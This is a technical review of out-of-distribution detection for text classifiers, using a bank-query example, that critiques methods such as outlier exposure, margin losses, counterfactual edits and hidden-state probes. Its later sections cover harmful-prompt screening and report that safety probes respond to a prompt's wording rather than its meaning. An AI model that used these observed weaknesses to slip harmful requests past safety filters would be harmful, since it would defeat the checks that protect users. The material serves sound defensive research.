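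The method needs only features and predicted classes, so a developer could apply it to text. But it relies on new inputs lying near the boundaries between known classes, and a mortgage question with strong cues for "pending card payment" may lie well inside that class's region.

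## Training on near-miss examples

A classifier may be able to separate its 77 classes without distinguishing a mortgage from a card. If the network discards that difference, a detector cannot use it. Developers can change the training so that the network has to use the difference.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune a trained classifier on labelled ID texts and, at the same time, on unlabelled outliers from another collection. They call this outlier exposure. For $K$ classes, the loss is

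$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability for an outlier $x'$, so training lowers the top probability on outliers. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms and was 1 for text. If a classifier with three classes assigns probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1% to an outlier, the second term is 2.72, compared with 1.10 for an even split.

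What the network learns from this depends on the outliers. Suppose the training data contains "Why does my card payment show as pending?" with its label, and the same question about a mortgage as an outlier. The network can make both loss terms small only by using the word "mortgage". If the outliers are encyclopedia sentences instead, the network can make both terms small by responding to style, and it may still classify the mortgage question with high confidence.

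Hendrycks and colleagues used encyclopedia sentences from the WikiText-2 collection and tested on OOD texts from other sources. The false alarm rate below is the share of ID texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of OOD texts.

| ID data | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
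| TREC, types of question | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST, film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Training on outliers from one source helped the network detect outliers from others. Artificial outliers made by adding noise to images were less useful, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other OOD images.

### Pushing the known classes apart

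In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) train without outliers. They add a loss that pulls together the features of texts from the same class and pushes different classes apart, hoping that out-of-distribution inputs will then fall outside the tighter clusters.

One version is the supervised contrastive loss. In a batch of $M$ texts, let $z_i$ be the features of text $i$ scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ the other texts of its class:

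$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

The loss falls as a text becomes more similar to its own class than to the rest of the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply. Once the classes are reasonably far apart, its gradient is tiny and training stops separating them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a margin loss, which uses the unscaled features $h_i$, of dimension $d$, and the texts $N(i)$ from other classes:

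$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\ \xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. Suppose each text has one feature, with two "pending" messages at 0 and 2 and two "declined" messages at 3 and 4. The margin is then 4. The messages at 2 and 3 are the only pair from different classes with a smaller squared distance, which is 1, so training pushes them apart.

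The table gives AUROC and FPR95 (the share of OOD texts accepted) for Mahalanobis distance in a large RoBERTa model.

| OOD data | Ordinary training | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other datasets, average | 98.5% / 7.3% | 99.5% / 1.7% |
| One held-out question type | 75.5% / 56.1% | 76.6% / 61.3% |
| One held-out newsgroup | 77.2% / 74.1% | 78.5% / 72.7% |

The margin loss removed most of the remaining errors on other datasets, while the supervised contrastive loss made them slightly more common (10.5%). The margin loss raised AUROC by about one point on held-out classes, but lowered MSP's AUROC on the held-out question type from 73.7% to 64.1%. This is not very surprising, because pushing "pending" away from "declined" does not require the network to use the word "mortgage", and could even pull the mortgage question further into the "pending" cluster.

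### Outliers written by language models

Outliers that resemble the training data but belong to new classes would be more useful, and a language model can write them. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) first have GPT-3 extend the list of known labels, then use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels. Next, they show a smaller model, GPT-J, one example from each known class and prompt it for an example of a new label. The examples keep the style close to the training data, and the new label should change the class. They generated 100,000 outliers.

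Many of these were not outliers. Xu and colleagues read 400 generated news stories and found that only 41% came from new classes, while about half belonged to known ones. Outlier exposure would train the classifier to be maximally unsure about all of them, including perfectly ordinary sports stories. Their own loss is more lenient. With $c(x)$ for the top probability, it adds to the classification loss the term

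$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{in}},\,x_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\ c(x_{\text{out}})-c(x_{\text{in}}))\big]$$

If the classifier gives an outlier a confidence of 0.90 and a known text 0.70, the pair adds 0.20 to the loss. Once the outlier's confidence falls below 0.70, the pair adds nothing, whereas outlier exposure would keep pushing the outlier's prediction towards an even split across the classes.

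BERT was trained on four datasets with some classes held out. The true name of each held-out class was deleted from the list of new labels before any examples were generated. The table gives AUROC for detecting the held-out classes.

| Outliers in training | Loss | TREC-10 (questions) | AG News | Emotion (tweets) | TACRED (relations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% |
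| Wikipedia text | Lenient | 81.0% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 45.2% |
| Generated | Lenient | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% |
| Generated | Outlier exposure | 74.2% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 53.5% |
| Real, from the held-out classes | Lenient | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 63.1% |
| Real, from the held-out classes | Outlier exposure | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 89.0% |

With the lenient loss, generated outliers beat Wikipedia text on every dataset and lowered accuracy on the known classes by less than 0.2 points. With outlier exposure, generated outliers cut accuracy on TREC-10's known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%, because 100,000 noisy outliers far outnumbered the 2,800 training questions. Outlier exposure is the better loss when the outliers are clean, so a developer who can check them by hand should probably use it. As few as 1,000 generated examples improved a combined measure of accuracy and abstention on all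 four datasets.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger generator, Llama 3 70B. To generate near-OOD data, they put ID examples in the prompt. For far-OOD data, they had the model write a few seed examples and put those in the prompt instead. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to output one of three labels: positive, negative or OOD. The table shows FPR95, with ID texts as the positive class.

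| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | GSM8K, maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | SST-2, film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, toxic and harmless statements | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails, one category of harm | Two other categories | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails, one category of harm | Two further categories | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

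The gains over MSP are very large, but they are weaker evidence about new classes than they appear. ToxiGen has the same two labels as Civil Comments, so detecting it means detecting a different source. The BeaverTails rows are closer to the mortgage problem because their texts come from one collection and differ in the kind of harm. In those rows, the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD texts, and in the first, accuracy on the known labels also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Abbas and colleagues seem to have generated a separate set of outliers for each test dataset, so whoever wrote the prompts knew what kind of text the test would contain.

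### DROID's mixtures

*DROID* needs no language model to make its outliers. It trains a small classifier with one extra class for unknown requests, on top of two sentence encoders whose weights stay fixed. Half of the examples for the extra class are questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The other half are points in feature space, each a random mixture of two requests from different known classes:

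$$h = \theta h_{\beta} + (1-\theta)h_{\alpha}, \qquad \theta \sim U(0,1)$$

Such points fill the gaps between class clusters. (A tenth of them have $\theta$ below 0.05 or above 0.95, so they are nearly identical to a real known request.)

DROID averaged an F1 of 94.1% on unknown requests and 87.4% on known ones in Banking77 tests with 25%, 50% and 75% of classes known. DA-ADB, which learns a boundary for each class, averaged 79.3% and 80.5%. The outliers probably don't explain DROID's lead, because an earlier method trained on the same two kinds of outlier reached only 71.7% and 76.9%. Increasing DROID's outliers from 100 of each kind to 500 raised F1 on unknown requests by between 1.4 and 4.2 points. The encoders mattered more. With a quarter of the classes known, replacing an encoder adapted to digital-assistant requests with a generic one lowered F1 by 5.7 points on unknown requests and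 25 on known ones.

The test set also inflates the result. It combines the held-out Banking77 classes with CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests, most of which have nothing to do with banking. With 75% of classes known, adding these requests raises F1 from 40% to 63% for a detector that flags every input.

### Outliers that nobody imagined

One objection is that a detector trained on imagined outliers will catch only the kinds somebody imagined. Results on CLINC150 and AG News support this. Larson and colleagues found that BERT caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 after training on 100 real examples. On AG News, Wikipedia text raised AUROC by less than two points, while real examples of the missing class raised it by at least 15.

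Xu and colleagues tested the objection in part by deleting the name of the missing class from the generated labels. The detector still improved, but close relatives of that name stayed on the list, such as despair and disappointment when the held-out emotion was sadness. A stronger test was to give the generator the exact name of the missing class. This raised average AUROC only from 79.4% to 80.6%, compared with 88.0% for real examples under the same loss. Failing to guess the class therefore lowered AUROC by about one point, and using generated text instead of real text lowered it by about seven more. GPT-J is a weak model by current standards, and a newer one would presumably close some of that gap.

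Abbas and colleagues trained one detector on synthetic stand-ins for ToxiGen and for maths problems, then tested it on programming problems. It accepted none of them at the 95% setting. The detector had not seen this kind of outlier in training, but the test was easy because programming problems look far more like maths problems than like online comments.

The results on TACRED support the objection most strongly. The task is to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a person and a company, and training on generated outliers barely raised the AUROC above chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that when a pair of entity types occurs in only one class during training, the classifier relies on that pair alone to predict the class. They concede that outliers a language model would not predict may still confuse a classifier trained this way.

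The objection is therefore about half right. Training on outliers seems to help detect unseen ones when they differ from the known texts in the same features as the training outliers. Otherwise it helps little.

### Counterfactual edits with their correct labels

Training on outliers makes a classifier less certain about similar inputs. Counterfactual edits come with their correct labels, so training on them instead teaches the classifier how to label such inputs. If a bank adds "Why does my card payment show as declined?" under "declined card payment", the classifier should answer correctly instead of abstaining.

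Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with and without the versions that crowd workers had edited to reverse the sentiment.

| Training reviews | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 93.2% | 93.9% |

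With training sets of equal size, including the edits raised accuracy by nine points on edited reviews and lowered it by about two on ordinary ones. Adding the edits to a large training set did not lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. Some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since the classifier in the second row does better on edited reviews than on ordinary ones. But those habits can't explain all of it, because accuracy also rose on unedited text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. In the simpler linear classifiers, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment once each review appeared with both labels.

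The trade-off was less favourable for inference pairs. With 8,300 training pairs, replacing most of the originals with edits raised accuracy on edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Kaushik and colleagues measured only classification accuracy and did not test whether the edits improve out-of-distribution detection.

### When editors change only one feature

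Later studies found smaller benefits or none. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. In its example, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "eating something" to "drinking something". A model trained on such edits may learn that only the verb matters and so miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

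They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is $y$ times a fixed mean plus noise with a variance of 1. Take two relevant features, the verb with a mean of 0.6 and the number with a mean of 0.8, and one spurious feature with a mean of 1 that may stop predicting the label after training. With unlimited data, least-squares regression gives the weights

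$$w = \frac{\mu}{1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2} = \frac{(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1)}{3} = (0.20,\ 0.27,\ 0.33)$$

so the model relies most on the spurious feature. Now add an edited copy of every example, with the label reversed and the relevant features changed to match. The spurious feature has the same value in both copies, so it no longer predicts anything and its weight drops to zero. If the editors change only the verb, the same thing happens to the number. The table shows what follows when the spurious feature becomes pure noise at test time. The error is the average squared difference from the output of the ideal model, which ignores the spurious feature.

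| Edits in training | Weights (verb, number, spurious) | Error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.33 | 0.167 | 76% |
| Verb and number | 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Verb only | 0.44, 0, 0 | 0.235 | 73% |

Partial edits remove the spurious feature but also a relevant one, and in this example the model does worse than with no edits. With means scaled this way, that happens whenever the edited feature's squared mean is below 0.5 (it is 0.36 here). Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between the two relevant features.

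They found the same effect in real edits when they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of one type. Compared with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs, training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on single-word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on changes of negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Contradictions in SNLI often contain a word such as "not", and this pattern was stronger in the edited pairs. Training on them lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on pairs with "and false is not true" added.

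This harm does not always occur. When edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training pairs, the model trained on insertions did about as well as the baseline on the other types of edit. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. A bank that adds edits to its training data should still vary them, so that "pending" and "declined" are not the only words that change.

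### Edits that change the background

In *BARLE*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022) edit texts for the opposite purpose. They want to detect background shifts, so they try to keep the label and change everything else. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, replaces randomly chosen words one at a time. For example, "A sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which is still praise. Duan and colleagues treat the rewritten texts as outliers and use Zhou and colleagues' margin loss to push them away from the originals. A second loss term separates the known classes.

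The table gives AUROC for Mahalanobis distance. In every row the OOD texts have the same classes as the ID texts.

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | Outliers from a translation dataset | BARLE's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions, five topics | AG News | 88.8% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews | 53.7% | 72.7% | 80.3% |
| Amazon book reviews | Kitchen product reviews | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

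Training on these edits makes a detector respond more strongly to a change of source. Duan and colleagues did not test the detector on new classes. It would probably work less well for a bank that wants to accept unusual wording, because paraphrases would look more like outliers.

Random replacements also preserve the label only for some tasks. Duan and colleagues used a sentiment lexicon to check that their edited film reviews had much the same mix of praise and complaint as the originals. But in a bank query such as "Why does my card payment show as pending?", the same procedure could replace "card" with "mortgage", which creates an input from a new class, or "pending" with "declined", which creates a counterfactual edit. A bank could use all three kinds of rewrite if people first labelled paraphrases and "declined" messages as ordinary examples of their classes and mortgage questions as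 outliers. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested that combination.

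## Signals inside large language models

A large language model learns to distinguish text about mortgages from text about cards before anyone gives it a list of classes, because the two kinds of text continue differently. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that use the values a model computes internally while processing a text. These detectors need access to those values, so they work with open models but not with models available only through a service that returns text.

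### From hidden state to score

Most large language models are decoders, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The network represents every token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2 7B). Each layer updates a token's vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

In a decoder, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole message. In "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?", for example, the state at "my" would be the same if the next word were "card". Detectors therefore usually use the last token's state as the text's features, and apply Mahalanobis distance, KNN or cosine similarity to it as they would to a classifier's features.

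Scores based on logits need more adaptation, because a decoder has a logit for each token in its vocabulary, not for each class. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template that asks for a label and used the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive", to represent that class. The highest probability among these tokens serves as MSP, and their logits give an energy score. If two class names start with the same token, the developer has to rename one of them.

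### LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of open models Meta released in 2023. Without fine-tuning, cosine similarity to known examples had an AUROC of about 99% or more at every size when the OOD texts came from other datasets. This performance is not unique to large language models, since a large RoBERTa matched the smallest LLaMA with 20 Newsgroups as ID (99.8% for both). With the same ID data, MSP had an AUROC of only 44% to 62%, because a model without fine-tuning often fails to produce a class name.

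The harder tests used the banking and travel domains of CLINC150 and held out half of the classes in each. FPR95 is the share of held-out requests accepted.

| Parameters | Banking, cosine: AUROC / FPR95 | Banking, MSP: AUROC | Travel, cosine: AUROC / FPR95 | Travel, MSP: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 89.1% / 58.7% | 72.0% | 88.7% / 73.8% | 58.4% |
| 13 billion | 90.3% / 51.4% | 73.9% | 92.2% / 73.0% | 63.9% |
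| 30 billion | 91.0% / 42.4% | 73.3% | 92.8% / 52.3% | 65.0% |
| 65 billion | 95.6% / 20.0% | 82.3% | 97.6% / 7.6% | 73.9% |

Larger versions of RoBERTa had shown little or no improvement on held-out classes, but the models here span a much wider range of sizes, and most of the gain in banking came with the largest one.

Fine-tuning improved detection about as much as using a larger model. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained the smallest LLaMA to generate the names of the known banking classes, which raised the AUROC of cosine similarity to 96.4% and cut FPR95 to 14.7%. Ten examples per class were enough for an AUROC of 96.8%, while a fine-tuned large RoBERTa reached only 79.3%. With "bank balance" as a known class and "bill balance" held out, RoBERTa mistook most questions about bills for questions about the bank balance. LLaMA usually distinguished the two, although it failed on "what is the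 balance on my bills".

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to its embeddings, which vary more in direction than RoBERTa's. On the banking requests, pairs of different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 in RoBERTa and 0.55 in LLaMA. If all embeddings point in almost the same direction, their cosine similarities can vary only slightly.

LLaMA probably does better on the banking requests mainly because its features contain more of the difference between a bank balance and a bill. A direction shared by all embeddings is probably not the main reason. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so very small differences between them can be enough, as RoBERTa's 99.8% on 20 Newsgroups shows. Mahalanobis distance also removes any shared direction by measuring each text from a class centre, but the fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached only 82.1% with it on the banking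 requests, compared with 95.8% for LLaMA.

### A readout at the best layer

The last layer prepares the model to predict the next token, so the signs of an unfamiliar request may be clearer in an earlier layer. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches all the layers for these signs. It is intended for a company's assistant that should reject requests outside its range before the language model uses any computation to generate an answer.

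SCOPE leaves the language model unchanged. For each layer $\ell$, it takes the last token's hidden state $z_\ell(x)$ and fits a logistic regression that separates known requests from a set of example OOD requests:

$$S_\ell(x) = \sigma(w_\ell^\top z_\ell(x) + b_\ell)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a high score means OOD. SCOPE then measures each layer's AUROC on further development examples and keeps the layer with the highest. This linear readout is the same kind of probe that Chen and colleagues used to test for sentence length. If the company is already running the model, the probe adds only about 1.5% to the processing time for a request.

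### A threshold with a limit on false rejections

SCOPE sets its threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits the rate of false rejections without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The developer sets aside $M$ known requests that played no part in fitting the readout, computes their scores, and chooses a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$. The threshold $\tau$ is the value that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of those scores do not exceed. For a new known request, Li, Wang and colleagues give the bound

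$$P(S(x) > \tau) \leq \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

Suppose a bank sets aside 99 messages and tolerates wrongly rejecting 5% of messages from the same source. The threshold is the 95th lowest score. A new message from that source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places lead to rejection, so the chance of rejection is 5%, within the bound of 6%.

The argument assumes that the calibration messages and the new message are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This assumption fails if customers start to write differently, or if a new card prompts many questions that were rare during calibration. The bound also applies only to the average over all known messages. If one class makes up 5% of them, the gate could reject every message in that class and none of the others and still stay within a 5% limit.

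The bound also doesn't guarantee that the gate catches any OOD messages, since rejecting 5% of messages at random would satisfy it. In one test, with 20 Newsgroups as ID and MNLI's sentence pairs as OOD, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84% but caught none of the OOD texts at the conformal threshold. The sentence pairs scored as more unusual than most of the newsgroup posts, but less unusual than the top 5%.

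### Evidence over a stream

The last part of SCOPE tests whether a whole stream of messages contains more rejections than known messages would produce. It starts a running number, $E$, at 1. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the bound above and $p_1$ a higher rejection rate that the developer picks in advance. Each rejection multiplies $E$ by $p_1/\bar\varepsilon$, and each acceptance multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-\bar\varepsilon)$.

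If the true rejection rate is at most $\bar\varepsilon$, these multiplications do not increase $E$ on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of $E$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often someone checks. Li, Wang and colleagues use $p_1 = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so the alarm sounds when $E$ reaches 100. With the bank's bound of 6%, a rejection multiplies $E$ by 5 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74, so three rejections in a row take $E$ from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

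With these settings, $E$ tends to grow only if the gate rejects more than about 15% of the stream. Suppose 5% of the bank's messages are OOD, and the gate rejects all of them along with 6% of the rest. It then rejects 10.7% of the stream, so $E$ will usually shrink and never reach 100. The experiments used streams containing only OOD messages, which are much easier to recognise as a group. Even there, an alarm could occur when the gate missed most of the messages. On a stream from unknown Banking77 classes, Mahalanobis distance rejected only 18% of messages, yet $E$ reached 100 in 76% of the runs.

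### Examples from the test classes

SCOPE's most impressive result on similar classes comes from Banking77, with 38 classes known and 39 unknown. Using Llama-2 7B, the linear readout had an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 67.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 46.8% for MSP. (The same table has identical Banking77 figures for cosine distance and energy, which suggests a copying error.)

The comparison is uneven because the readout trains on example OOD messages and the other two scores do not. The paper's appendix describes these examples as the training split of the "OOD side" of Banking77. Since the 38 known and 39 unknown classes make up all 77, the examples must come from the same 39 classes as the OOD test messages. The readout was therefore trained on other messages asking the same unknown questions, which makes it an ordinary classifier with two classes, known and unknown. Its 95.8% shows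 that Llama-2's hidden states contain information that separates these two groups of questions, but not that the readout would detect a kind of question missing from its training examples.

A second table in the paper reports an AUROC of only 45% for a logistic readout on this split. Li, Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The second table may use a different language model, but that alone is unlikely to account for a drop from 95.8% to below chance.

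The 67.1% for Mahalanobis distance is the more relevant figure for a bank without examples of unknown questions, and it is poor. Lin and Gu's KNN distance reached 92.7% on held-out Banking77 classes. The splits differ, but these results don't suggest that a large model's unadapted features are better than a small classifier's.

### Paraphrases of known requests

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested 500 paraphrases of known Banking77 messages, written by the language model Qwen2.5-14B. The paraphrases keep the correct classes of the original messages, so a detector should accept them. The table compares this test with the one on unknown classes. "Rejected" is the share of messages scoring above the conformal threshold, which rejects about 5% of ordinary known messages. PCA measures how far a text lies outside the main directions in which known texts vary.

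| Score | Unknown classes: AUROC / rejected | Paraphrases: AUROC / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 70% / 18% | 100% / 100% |
| PCA | 62% / 12% | 98% / 89% |
| KNN | 60% / 9% | 95% / 73% |
| Linear readout | 45% / 4% | 60% / 13% |

The three distance scores do nearly the opposite of what the bank needs. Mahalanobis distance rejects every paraphrase, though the classifier could probably have handled them, and accepts 82% of the questions that fit no known class. The conformal threshold was meant to limit false rejections of known requests to about 5%, but the rate on the paraphrases was 100% because they violate the exchangeability assumption behind that bound.

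The choice of layer may have made this worse. For the paraphrase test, the example OOD data came from 20 Newsgroups, so SCOPE picked the layer that best separated bank messages from newsgroup posts. That layer may well represent style and source strongly. The linear readout's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the readout had learned to recognise newsgroup posts, and it can accept a paraphrased bank message without any information about what the customer wants. Text from a language model may also have a recognisable style, so paraphrases by real customers might cause fewer false rejections.

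### Probes that follow the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more closely whether hidden-state signals follow meaning. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, then used the language model GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless by replacing the dangerous content and keeping the grammar. These counterfactual edits turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread".

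The probes correctly labelled at least 98.6% of held-out prompts from the original collections, but recognised only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited prompts to remove the form they shared with the harmful ones, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The meaning was harmless both times, so the probes must have been responding to the form of the request. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original collections, at 84% to 100%.

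Probes also performed poorly on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1 8B, trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTails, recognised 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. Probes on the first and middle layers also failed on AdvBench, so choosing a different layer may not solve the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related problem with probes on Google's models, where those trained on short texts failed on long ones.

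Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They trained every probe on harmful prompts from one collection and ordinary prompts from another, so no probe had to learn to separate "How to make a bomb" from its harmless counterpart. Kaushik and colleagues' classifiers improved on edited reviews when the training data included both the original and edited versions, and probes might improve in the same way. When asked directly, the same language models labelled at least 96.5% of ordinary and harmful prompts correctly, so they can distinguish the two, although that test did not include the edited prompts.

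Hidden states may also add little when the aim is to detect wrong answers, as it is when "pending" becomes "declined". In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from a model's outputs, then added the model's hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points on open-ended questions and 3.9 on multiple-choice ones. Sorting a message into one of 77 classes is closer to answering a multiple-choice question, so a bank might see some benefit, but it should first make full use of the output probabilities.

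### Harmful prompts as departures from ordinary ones

Prompt screening can also be treated as OOD detection, with ordinary prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that filters trained on known attacks will always lag behind new ones, so a detector should learn what safe use looks like and flag departures from it. Their method, T3, uses embeddings from three text encoders instead of the hidden states of the model it protects. It trains on about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones.

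For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics from nearest neighbours. Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with three safe reference prompts at 0, 1 and 3 and a new prompt at 4. Each reference prompt has an interval around it that extends in both directions by the distance to the nearest other reference prompt. Only the interval around 3, which runs from 1 to 5, contains the new prompt.

- Precision records whether any interval contains the new prompt, so it is 1.
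- Density is the share of intervals that contain it, 1/3.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that are closer to the new prompt than its nearest neighbour among the other test prompts.
- Coverage records whether there is any such reference prompt.

If the nearest other test prompt is at 6.5, recall is 1/3 and coverage is 1, but if it is at 4.5, both are 0. This example uses one neighbour, but the method allows more. Three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 then fits a model of how these numbers vary for safe prompts and flags prompts with unusual values.

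The results below are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine as that model.

| Harmful texts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Davidson, hateful and offensive tweets | 99.1% | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments, toxic online comments | 96.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 93.4% | 25.2% |
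| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 60.8% | 87.6% |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 58.0% | 87.6% |

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues compare the 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for "the best baseline", a safety model called DuoGuard. But in their own table, Google's Perspective API, a service that rates toxicity, did better than DuoGuard, with 51.7%. On Civil Comments, Perspective did better than T3, with 14.1%.

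It is also unclear what FPR95 measures here. The paper defines it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported figure was 4.35%, which equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but not a whole number of the 250 safe ones. The OR-Bench figures likewise fit its 600 harmful prompts and not its 1,500 safe ones. FPR95 therefore seems to be the share of harmful prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. If so, the paper's claim that T3 cuts needless refusals by 75% does not follow, because every detector compared has its threshold set to flag 5% of safe prompts.

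### Neighbours in the test set

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test, which helps T3 on benchmarks. In a test set of thousands of offensive tweets, each tweet has close neighbours among the others, so both statistics fall. A single harmful prompt in a day of ordinary traffic would have few close neighbours and could look typical. When Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues removed the two statistics, FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

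T3 adapts a method for images that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Forte*. They acknowledge that the method depends on the other test items but consider this harmless in practice, because a deployed detector also receives a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. However, the proportions matter, and harmful prompts usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of a benchmark.

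### Harm, or a different source

T3's safe prompts are mostly instructions and questions for an assistant, from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful texts in the first two rows of the table are tweets. A detector that picked out tweets, whether or not they were harmful, would also score close to 100% on those rows. Similarly, the image method in *Forte* separated two collections of knee scans almost perfectly, and Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues took this as a sign that the hospitals and studies had produced the images differently.

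XSTest and BeaverTails contain harmful questions in plain language, which look more like ordinary prompts to an assistant. On these benchmarks, T3 was not far above chance, while DuoGuard, which was trained on harmful examples, reached AUROCs of 84.2% and 85.3%. T3's AUROC was higher on WildGuardMix, at 88.8%, but that test counted every prompt written in an adversarial style as harmful, even if the request was harmless, so a detector of unusual style was credited for false alarms.

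Two tests drew their in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts from the same dataset. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, no method did much better than chance. This is weak evidence against T3, because the preferred responses also contain a lot of toxic language. OR-Bench is a fairer test because it contains both toxic prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. T3 trained on 3,500 of the safe prompts and reached an AUROC of 93.4%. This suggests that the embeddings carry some information about harm, and not only about which dataset a text came from, although the safe and toxic prompts may still differ in how they are written.

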